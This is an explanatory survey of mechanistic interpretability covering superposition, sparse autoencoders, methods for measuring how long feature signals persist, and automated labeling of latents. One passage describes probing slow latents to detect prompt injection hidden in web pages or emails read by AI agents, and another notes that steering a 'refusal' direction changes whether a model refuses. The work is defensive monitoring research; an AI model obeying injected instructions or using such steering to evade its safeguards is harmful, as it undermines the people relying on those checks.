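# Naming and classifying neural network features that are transient or depend on context

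## What an internal feature is and what a name for it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains how a neural network behaves by examining the computations inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for patterns, called features, in a model's internal numbers, match each one to something a person would recognise, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge, and give it a short name. Many features carry different information in different contexts, but other people who rely on the names to monitor the model or try to change its behaviour assume that each feature carries the same information wherever it appears.

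### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the token's activation. A list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space and describe what they find in geometric terms.

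Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In later layers, even the activation for "the" can therefore hold a lot of information about the text before it.

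A neuron is one coordinate in the middle of an MLP block. The block applies a function to each coordinate separately, typically one like ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This is some reason to treat single neurons as natural units. No such operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, so researchers look for directions there instead. A direction is a fixed line in activation space. To measure how strongly an activation x points along a direction d of length one, they compute the projection d·x by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

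The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. The weak version applies only to some concepts, while the strong version applies to all of them and treats any activation as roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The success of linear methods supports the weak version, but researchers have also found concepts that lie along curves or spread over several interacting parts of the space.

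Researchers often use three methods to study features. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Steering means pushing an activation along a direction and observing how the output changes. Ablation means removing something from the network, often by setting it to zero, and observing what stops working. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but only steering and ablation, which intervene on the model, can show that the information affects what the model does.

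### Why single neurons did not match single concepts

Some neurons respond to a single concept, and researchers call these monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons that detect curves in image-recognition networks, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

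The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it has to store them as overlapping directions. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has room for two numbers and needs to keep track of three concepts: French, law and cooking. Only two directions can stand at right angles on a flat surface, but three fit if they spread out evenly, 120 degrees apart:

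- French = (1, 0)
- law = (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of the three directions is −0.5. For a French text that is neither legal nor about cooking, the activation is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only French. For a French legal text, the activation is the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the correct two concepts remain at half strength. For a French legal text about cooking, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), and none of the concepts can be recovered. Storing concepts this way causes few errors as long as they seldom occur together.

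Neither of the two numbers corresponds to a single concept. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for both law and cooking. Someone who inspected only that number would find it polysemantic and could not tell a legal text from a recipe, even though the three directions are distinct.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and rarity, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle in the example above. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially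 with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D. Only one situation can hold at a time, and each calls for a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and gives equal probability to three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two concepts. Barez and colleagues also caution that superposition in large language models is a hypothesis, and that observing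 polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

### The move from neurons to dictionary entries

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. Two equations describe it, in the form that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) use in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, with shorter symbols:

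f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first equation encodes an activation x by multiplying it by a table of learned weights E, adding an offset b, and applying a function σ whose output is never negative. The result f is much longer than x. Each entry of f is a latent, which is active when it is above zero. The second equation decodes f into x̂, a reconstruction of x, by adding an offset c to a weighted sum of the columns of D. Each latent has one column, called its decoder direction.

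In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values, weighted by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

The sparsity constraint makes the answer usable, because with more latents than dimensions, many combinations rebuild the same activation. In the triangle example, the French legal text at (0.5, 0.87) results from French, law and cooking at strengths 1, 1 and 0, but also from 2, 2 and 1, or 3, 3 and 2. The penalty selects 1, 1 and 0, which matches how a person would describe the text. But if the dictionary has a spare entry that points straight at (0.5, 0.87), that latent alone rebuilds the activation at strength 1, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. If French legal texts are common enough in the training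 data, the SAE will tend to give the combination an entry of its own. Sparsity favours short descriptions of activations, and these don't necessarily match the concepts people use.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made the case for SAEs in 2023. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, learning dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The latents they studied were easier to interpret than the neurons, but they left open whether a model is fundamentally made of such features. By mid-2024, other teams had applied the method to models with billions of parameters, and researchers hoped that each latent, rather than each neuron, would correspond to one concept.

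It has since become more modest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that latents do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity, because different dictionaries can account for the same activations. A larger dictionary may replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A general latent may also fail to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead, which is called feature absorption. Many latents are also not sparse. Sun and colleagues examined dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and are hard to interpret from the examples that activate them. To test whether these were by-products of training, they ablated the part of activation space that the latents spanned and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents, so the original ones had reflected something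 in the residual stream.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether the lack of a unique decomposition is a defect. Feature splitting looks like a failure only if one expects a single true decomposition, and they would rather judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. That standard is reasonable, but it limits how widely a name applies. If several dictionaries are equally good, a name belongs to an entry in one of them, and the others may not contain that entry.

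### What researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four objects that the word can refer to. A feature's name depends on different things for each of them.

| What "feature" refers to | How researchers pick it out | What the name depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | It is already a coordinate of the network | Whether the neuron responds to one concept or several |
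| A direction | They fit a line to examples, often with a probe | The examples they chose |
| A dictionary entry | They train an SAE and take one of its latents | The dictionary's size and the random start of its training |
| A circuit component | They look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour | The behaviour and the prompts they tested |

Recent papers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for SAE units and treats their relation to human concepts as an open question. Williams and colleagues point out that the word is also confusing because it sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture.

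It is hard to give a general definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three. Under the first, a feature is any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Under the second, a feature is a property that people understand, which excludes any property that a network uses but people have not discovered. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. Elhage and colleagues loosely settled on the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

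The main disagreement today is over whether the definition of a feature should include meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, so calling something a feature is already a strong claim. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. Everyday usage falls between these definitions and treats a feature as a pattern in activations that people take to carry some particular information. It helps to reserve "latent" for an entry in an SAE's dictionary and "concept" for what a person says the feature is about.

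### What a name predicts

Someone who labels a latent "French text" predicts that it will be active on French text and inactive elsewhere, and that raising or lowering its activation will change how the model handles French. Bricken and colleagues made both predictions conditions for a useful decomposition, and also required a feature's effects to be consistent with the account of when it fires.

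Evidence for the first prediction is much easier to collect. Language models now write most labels by reading examples on which a latent is active, and the usual score measures how well the label predicts activity on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score does not confirm the latent's causal role, and that even random structure can score well. They also describe work on BERT, an early language model, in which a linear probe could read parts of speech from the activations with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words about as well as before. The label "part of speech" therefore described information that the activations contained but that BERT hardly used to predict words.

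Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. The name "refusal" fits this direction, but the successful intervention doesn't show that it is the model's only representation of refusal. Barez and colleagues observe that the same model may also represent refusal elsewhere and in other forms.

Both predictions assume that a feature's meaning stays the same across contexts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable when the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. A two-word label leaves out the context, which is harmless if the context makes no difference. But context can make a difference in at least four ways.

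### Four ways a feature can be transient or depend on context

A feature's signal may last only a few tokens, or may continue long after the token that triggered it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a period that varies widely between latents. Standard SAEs encode each token separately, so a latent can be zero at a token where part of its signal is still present. If a label gives no time span, readers can't tell whether the feature concerns the current word or the whole passage.

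The same direction may carry different content in different prompts. Sun and colleagues describe context-binding latents, which seem to track whichever idea is current. One pair in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The pair is consistent within each text, so the change is visible only when texts are compared. This differs from ordinary polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to the same odd mixture in every text. A direction's content can also change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated true from false answers, then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. True answers to questions about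 that topic moved to the "false" side, while answers to general questions stayed roughly where they had been.

Some representations form only when the model reads the prompt, so there is nothing to name beforehand. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which a model read sequences generated from a graph, a set of points with links between them, and formed a representation of the graph's structure as it read. Unlike a context-binding latent, which is a permanent slot with changing content, this structure itself comes from the prompt, so a catalogue compiled from other texts would have no entry for it.

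Finally, a feature may exist only at some stages of training or in some training runs. Elhage and colleagues saw abrupt jumps during training even in their toy networks, so a name that fits one saved copy of a model may not fit a later one. Separately trained models may also differ. Barez and colleagues find better support for the view that models converge on similar algorithms than for the view that they share the same internal representations. SAEs add their own variation. When researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its latents return, according to the same survey. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to return, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. The language model is the same in all these runs, so a latent that fails to return may be an artifact of one dictionary, and the information it picked up may still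 be in the network, spread over other latents.

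## Finding when a feature is active and how long its signal lasts

Describing a feature requires knowing where it is active. An SAE latent counts as active only where its value is above zero, but the model may carry the same information at many other tokens. For example, a model reading a long article about cosmology may represent the topic at every token, while a latent labelled "cosmology" is above zero only at "galaxy" and "redshift".

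### Why standard SAEs favour single tokens

A standard SAE's input contains context, but the SAE encodes each token separately, so its training doesn't reward using the same latents for the same context from one token to the next. Only a small number of latents, often around 20, are active per token, and many of them can be used to represent the identity of the current word.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of latents were activated by at least one single token. The most common tokens each had their own latent, while rarer tokens shared one with others of similar meaning. In layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, most latents responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The minority that did not had more interesting semantic behaviour. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues searched the published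 labels of one SAE for the word "the" and listed more than fifty latents that respond specifically to it.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the training objective. An SAE's total penalty is the sum of its penalties at each token. Minimising error plus a penalty is mathematically the same as finding the most probable latents under some prior assumption about them, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

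P(f₁, f₂, …, f_T) ∝ e^(−penalty(f₁)) × e^(−penalty(f₂)) × … × e^(−penalty(f_T))

Probabilities multiply like this when events are independent. The objective therefore assumes that the latents active at one token give no information about those active at the next, and that every token needs about the same number of latents.

Neither assumption fits language models. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily with position in the text. They prove that if the activations vary along more dimensions than the number of latents the SAE can activate at once, some neighbouring activations must receive different sets of latents. Someone watching one latent would then seem to see the feature switch off, although the model's state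 had barely changed.

Latents in standard SAEs do sometimes stay active for many tokens despite this bias, since data can override a prior assumption. Researchers have to measure how much signal standard SAEs miss.

### Measuring how long a signal lasts

The most direct method is to count how many tokens in a row a latent stays active. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) averaged the length of these runs for the 1,000 most widely active latents in each layer of several models. Runs grew longer with depth, most steeply over the first half of the network, and levelled off or shortened slightly over the last quarter. A duration measured at one layer may therefore not hold at another.

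Episode counts depend on the threshold for calling a latent active. Some SAEs set every value below a fixed cutoff to zero, and others keep only the largest few values at each token, so a weakly active latent can become inactive for one token and then active again. With a cutoff of 0.5, a latent whose values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 before the cutoff is applied has two episodes of two tokens instead of one episode of five. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that 5–11% of a typical latent's episodes are followed by exactly one inactive token and then another episode. Joining episodes separated by one token shows how much these gaps change the average episode length.

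Frequent latents cause the opposite problem, because a latent that fires on nearly everything has long episodes whatever the text is about. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with persistence lift, which is the probability that a latent fires in both of two neighbouring passages of one document, minus the same probability for passages from different documents. The paper uses this measure to compare ordinary SAEs with ones that encode whole passages.

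Luo and colleagues avoid the threshold at later tokens by measuring the projection p = d·x of the activation onto the latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent is active there. They define empirical persistence at a lag of τ tokens as

R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after the latent was active − average p overall) / (average p when the latent is active − average p overall)

R(τ) is 1 if the whole rise in the signal remains after τ tokens and 0 if the signal has returned to its average. Suppose a latent's projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 when the latent is active, and 2 sixteen tokens later. Then R(16) = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25, so a quarter of the rise remains, even if the latent has been at zero for most of that time.

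They computed R(τ) for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. For each model they trained two common kinds of SAE, neither designed to represent time. The text came from the Pile, a large English collection of books, web pages, papers and code. For comparison, they joined intact sentences from different documents, so that no subject continued from one sentence to the next.

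Median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural documents, but fell to about zero well before that in spliced text. Both declines roughly followed a power law, τ^(−β), with β about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. If the fit were exact, the signal after 64 tokens would be about 26% of its value after one token in natural text, and about 2% in spliced text.

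This is good evidence that persistence depends on the continuity of the document, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. An article about cosmology keeps supplying words like "galaxy", which can trigger the feature again, and splicing removes both those words and any memory of earlier sentences. Luo and colleagues also required each latent to fire at least 256 times, so the result mostly excludes rare latents, which are the hardest to name.

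A second experiment tested whether past latents help reconstruct later activations. Luo and colleagues took a standard SAE's reconstruction and added a weighted copy of the latents active some tokens earlier, with one weight per latent. On Pythia, latents from one token back removed 0.6–0.9% of the remaining error, and those from 32 tokens back removed 0.1–0.2%. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.4% at one token and 0.02% at sixteen. Latents from unrelated text gave no reduction. The effect is consistent but very small, and between 9% and 24% of latents had no positive weight even at a lag of one token.

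### Giving each latent its own timescale

Since some latents carry information forward and others do not, Luo and colleagues built an SAE that learns a timescale for each one. Their Persistent SAE begins like a standard SAE, by encoding the current token into a sparse list of values a(t), with about 20 active entries. It then mixes each value into a running state h(t):

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

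The decoder rebuilds the activation from h(t) instead of a(t). Here λ is a persistence coefficient, not the penalty weight in the earlier formula for training an SAE. Training learns a separate λ for each latent along with the other weights. A latent's λ rises if carrying its state forward reduces the error on later tokens, and falls otherwise. Capping λ at 0.999 keeps every timescale finite.

If a latent fires once and then stays at zero, its state is multiplied by λ at each token, so the state halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens.

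| λ | Tokens for the state to halve | Share of one firing that enters the state | Share of that left 10 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | 87% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.918 | 8.1 | 8% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.1% | 99% |

The state of a latent with a high λ changes little when the latent fires once, and becomes large only when it fires repeatedly. For example, if a latent with λ = 0.9 fires once at strength 10, its state rises only to 1. If it keeps firing at strength 10, the state climbs towards 10 and passes 5 at about the seventh token.

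Most latents ended up with short timescales. On Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, and it was almost the same whether training started from 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Luo and colleagues call the half of latents with the lowest λ "fast" and the top 1%, 164 out of 16,384, "slow". Fast latents respond to things like the phrase "all of", the word "In" at the start of a sentence, or a database command. Examples of slow latents include ones for cosmology, ethnic conflict and personal accounts of self-acceptance. These are slow only in relative terms, since the highest λ among the Gemma examples is 0.918, for cosmology, which gives a half-life of about eight tokens. Larger models tended to have higher values, and the median was 0.34 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

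When a language model wrote labels from examples and then used them to predict where latents would fire, it scored higher on fast latents (0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma) than on slow ones (0.84 and 0.79). Fast latents fire more than expected on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Someone who looks only at the word where a slow latent fires will therefore often find a comma, although the latent's state concerns the whole passage.

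A slow latent's firing and its state are also quite different signals. On a measure of sudden jumps between tokens, where lower is smoother, the states of slow latents on Gemma scored 0.03, compared with about 0.15 for standard SAEs. Their token-by-token activations scored 0.26, so they were jumpier than a standard SAE's. The state is smooth because it is averaged over time, and anyone labeling such a latent needs to specify whether the label describes the firing or the state.

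To find out what the states contain, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject. They scored the probe by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of latents gave 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% from the same SAE and 0.52 for a random 1% from a standard SAE.

An alternative that takes less compute is to average the latents of a trained standard SAE over time. With λ fixed at 0.9 for every latent, a probe that used the entire dictionary reached 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But averaging made reconstruction much worse. The share of variance explained fell from 0.73 to 0.25, and retraining the decoder brought it back only to 0.33. A probe limited to 1% of the averaged latents reached at most 0.65. Simple averaging is enough for someone who only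 wants to detect the subject. The Persistent SAE is more useful for naming features, because it concentrates the information in a few latents that a person could inspect.

Luo and colleagues also tried detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They replayed agents' records through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and standard SAEs detected the injection best at first, but their performance fell towards chance as the distance grew, while slow latents kept a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow latents' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether it answered that an injection had occurred. This shows that the slow latents influence the monitoring model, but not that they influence the agent that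 read the attack.

The learned state is unlikely to have held the signal for that long by itself, because at λ = 0.918 it retains less than a trillionth of its value after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal lasts partly because the state carries it forward and partly because the same latents fire again, since the language model's own activations still contain the earlier context. Renewed firing must account for nearly all of the retention at long distances, unless some latents have a λ much closer to 1 than those in their examples.

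### Reserving latents for slowly changing content

Bhalla and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach. They observed that the meaning of a text usually changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word, so their Temporal SAE divides its dictionary of latents into two groups before training. The high-level group, a fifth of the latents, learns to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, and the other four fifths learn to reconstruct what it misses.

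A contrastive loss then encourages the high-level group to change slowly. For each token, training compares the group's values with those at the previous token of the same text, and also with those at tokens from other texts in the batch. If s is the similarity between two sets of values, the main term of the loss is

−log( e^(s with the previous token) / sum of e^s over the previous token and tokens from other texts )

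The loss falls when the group's activations are similar on neighbouring tokens and differ between texts. Without the second condition, activations that never changed would also give a low loss.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on the same two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and tested them with probes for three properties of exam questions: the subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than standard SAEs on the first two and little or no worse on the third. On Gemma, they explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for standard SAEs. The high-level latents were also easier to steer with. Strong steering along ordinary latents often made the model repeat one token, while steering along high-level latents changed the subject and kept the text coherent.

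The results depend on choices made before training. Making half the latents high-level, instead of a fifth, raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.09 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.08. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of its immediate neighbour, had a similar effect. The two groups are therefore partly a product of these settings, so they don't show that the model itself has the same division.

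Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest latents switched at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later, unrelated text, perhaps because the model retained the earlier context. A label based on the words where such a latent fired later would describe the wrong passage.

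### Separating what the context predicts from what is new

Lubana and colleagues propose a larger change, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention module builds the predictable part as a weighted mixture of what came earlier in the text. The method subtracts this from the activation and encodes the remainder, which is the novel part, with an ordinary sparse encoder. It assumes independence between tokens only for the novel part, which is more plausible than assuming it for the whole activation.

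On stories, web text and code, the method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each was to the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow component and 0.18 on the fast one, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they captured mostly what changes quickly.

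In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes and tokens from different events did not, while SAE codes showed little such grouping. Another test used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable codes grouped the words in a way that matched the correct reading, while the SAE codes matched the misleading one. However, a code built by mixing earlier tokens will tend to be similar at neighbouring words whatever the grammar, so similarity alone doesn't show that the code represents the sentence's structure.

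In the most informative experiment, Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma sequences of words generated from an arbitrary graph. The predictable codes clearly reproduced the shape of the graph, while the SAE codes did so only in part. When the researchers replaced the code at the last token with that of another word in the graph, the model's predictions shifted to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words, an effect that no other code produced.

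The method's two parts compete during training, and with Llama models the novel part often took over suddenly until the researchers changed how it selects its active entries. The method also worked poorly in a late layer of Llama, where the model may already have discarded context it no longer uses. People can label the novel part's latents in the usual way. The main difficulty for naming is that the predictable part, which carries the contextual information, is not sparse. In a replication on Gemma by Luo and colleagues, the decoder used about 3,700 entries per token, and keeping only the largest 20 cut the variance explained from 0.62 to 0.29.

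### Fixed or learned roles

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both decide in advance which part of the code will carry slow content. Luo and colleagues object that this builds the researcher's expectations into the result, and prefer to let training set the timescales. They trained all the methods on Gemma 2 2B with the same dictionary size and amount of data:

| Method | How it sets timescales | Parameters | Variance explained |
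|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | It has none | 75.5 million | 0.73 |
| Temporal SAE | Two groups, fixed before training | 75.5 million | 0.70 |
| Persistent SAE | One learned coefficient per latent | 75.5 million, plus 16,384 coefficients | 0.73 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | A predictable and a novel part, fixed in the design | 1,112 million | 0.62 |

The comparison favours the Persistent SAE, but its inventors ran it, and the other methods did better when their own inventors tested them. Lubana and colleagues reported no loss of reconstruction on Gemma. They also found that a much narrower attention module worked about as well, so the parameter count could probably be much lower.

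Luo and colleagues also checked whether each method's timescales matched R(τ). Latents with a higher learned λ kept their signal for longer, but the two groups in the Temporal SAE were not clearly separated. This may be partly because the contrastive loss makes the latents' values similar at neighbouring tokens, whereas R(τ) measures the projection onto their decoder directions, sometimes hundreds of tokens later. A further experiment gives better support for separate timescales. When all latents had to share one λ, it settled at about 0.04, or almost no memory. When each latent had its own λ, 5% of the latents reached values above 0.44.

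Learning the timescales still leaves some of the researcher's assumptions in place. Each latent in a Persistent SAE has a single λ, fixed after training, so its state always decays exponentially. The measured signals declined more like a power law, which a mixture of many exponential curves can resemble, but each latent has only one curve. Lubana and colleagues would reply that every method makes such assumptions, and that the assumptions should at least match what researchers have measured in the activations.

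On present evidence, the learned coefficient is the better choice for naming individual latents. It adds almost no overhead and gives each label a number for how quickly the latent's state fades. Fixed groups are reasonable for selecting a pool of slow latents to monitor or steer, if the exact boundary between groups doesn't matter. Temporal Feature Analysis is better suited to structure that builds up over a whole passage, such as the graph, which no single latent in a standard SAE captures.

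### What a lasting signal does not show

A high R(τ) can come from a different feature than the one that fired, because directions in activation space overlap. Suppose the directions for "cosmology" and "particle physics" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a text moves from cosmology to particle physics, and particle physics is present at strength 4, the projection onto the cosmology direction will be 2 even if no cosmology remains. Checking which latents with similar directions are active at the later token can help detect this.

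A lasting signal can also reflect position in the text rather than topic. Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A latent that tracks distance from the start of the text could have high persistence in any long document, and someone who read only examples from the openings of articles might label it "introductions".

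R(τ) is also an average, so if a latent's signal lasts five tokens in code and five hundred in novels, R(τ) will describe neither. It is safer to measure persistence separately for different kinds of text before putting a time span in a label.

A signal can last while its content changes. For example, a context-binding latent's projection may stay high throughout an article that discusses a casino for 200 tokens and then turns to a hospital. R(τ) then stays close to 1, although the latent stands for the casino at token 100 and the hospital at token 300.

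## Writing a description from the examples

Once researchers know which texts activate a feature, they can use those texts to describe it. An SAE can have millions of latents, so a language model writes nearly all the labels, a process called automated interpretation. The model receives only a small sample of the texts, and almost any sample fits several labels. The labels it writes depend on which texts are in the sample, how many labels each feature may have, and whether a label describes what activates the feature or how the feature affects the output.

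### The automated pipeline

In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace this method to researchers at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a text. The correlation between predicted and real values reached 0.8 for only about 1,000 neurons.

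Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE latents:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record each latent's activation values.
2. For each latent, choose 40 examples of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where the latent is active, and ask a language model for a short description of the pattern.
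3. Give the description to a language model together with other examples, and measure how well it predicts which of them activate the latent.

A latent can get a label only if it fires on the text used in the first step. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer never fired. The figure was 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. It was 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that some latents fire only after a long context. Slow latents, such as the one for cosmology, also track passages too long to fit in the 32-token examples. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to describe such latents badly and left them for later work.

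Predicting an activation value for every token, as GPT-4 did, is called simulation. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate text that activates the latent from text that doesn't, and they propose cheaper scores. In detection, a language model reads whole examples and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads examples with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Both cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

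Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal what the label leaves out. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because a highlighted "is" clearly fits. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because sentences of all kinds contain such verbs. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the label identifies the word but not the context in which the latent responds to it.

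### Strong and weak activations

The simplest way to choose examples is to take those with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling at random from all activations and with sampling equally from each tenth of the activation range.

For one latent, a label written from the strongest examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. A label written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths was broader and also included "buff" and the television series *Buffy*. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broad one scored 0.95 and 0.93. The latent apparently responds in part to the letters "buff", which was not evident from the strongest examples.

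Including weak activations can also hide a pattern. For another latent, the label written from the strongest examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The label written from examples across the whole activation range was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

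Across more than 500 latents, sampling examples from the whole activation range gave better labels on average. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out text where the latent was inactive, but they missed more of the weak activations. A test doesn't reveal this fault if its active examples are all strong. Suppose a label fits every example in the strongest four tenths of the range and no other text. On 100 examples from those four tenths and 100 inactive ones, it is right every time. On ten examples from each tenth and 100 inactive ones, it is right 140 times out of 200, or 70%.

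The choice of inactive examples also matters. If a latent fires on a particular word only in legal documents, random inactive text will rarely contain that word, so the test can't show whether the label should mention law. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking some inactive examples from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions.

Even a careful score may not be repeatable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of the pipeline at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means the score depends only on the latent, and a value near 0 means it is mostly noise. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its value was 0.82–0.93 when only the wording of the label changed and 0.75–0.85 when a different language model wrote the label, but 0.07–0.18 when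 the researchers drew a new random sample of examples. Average scores hardly changed, but the ten latents that scored best on one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten that scored best on another.

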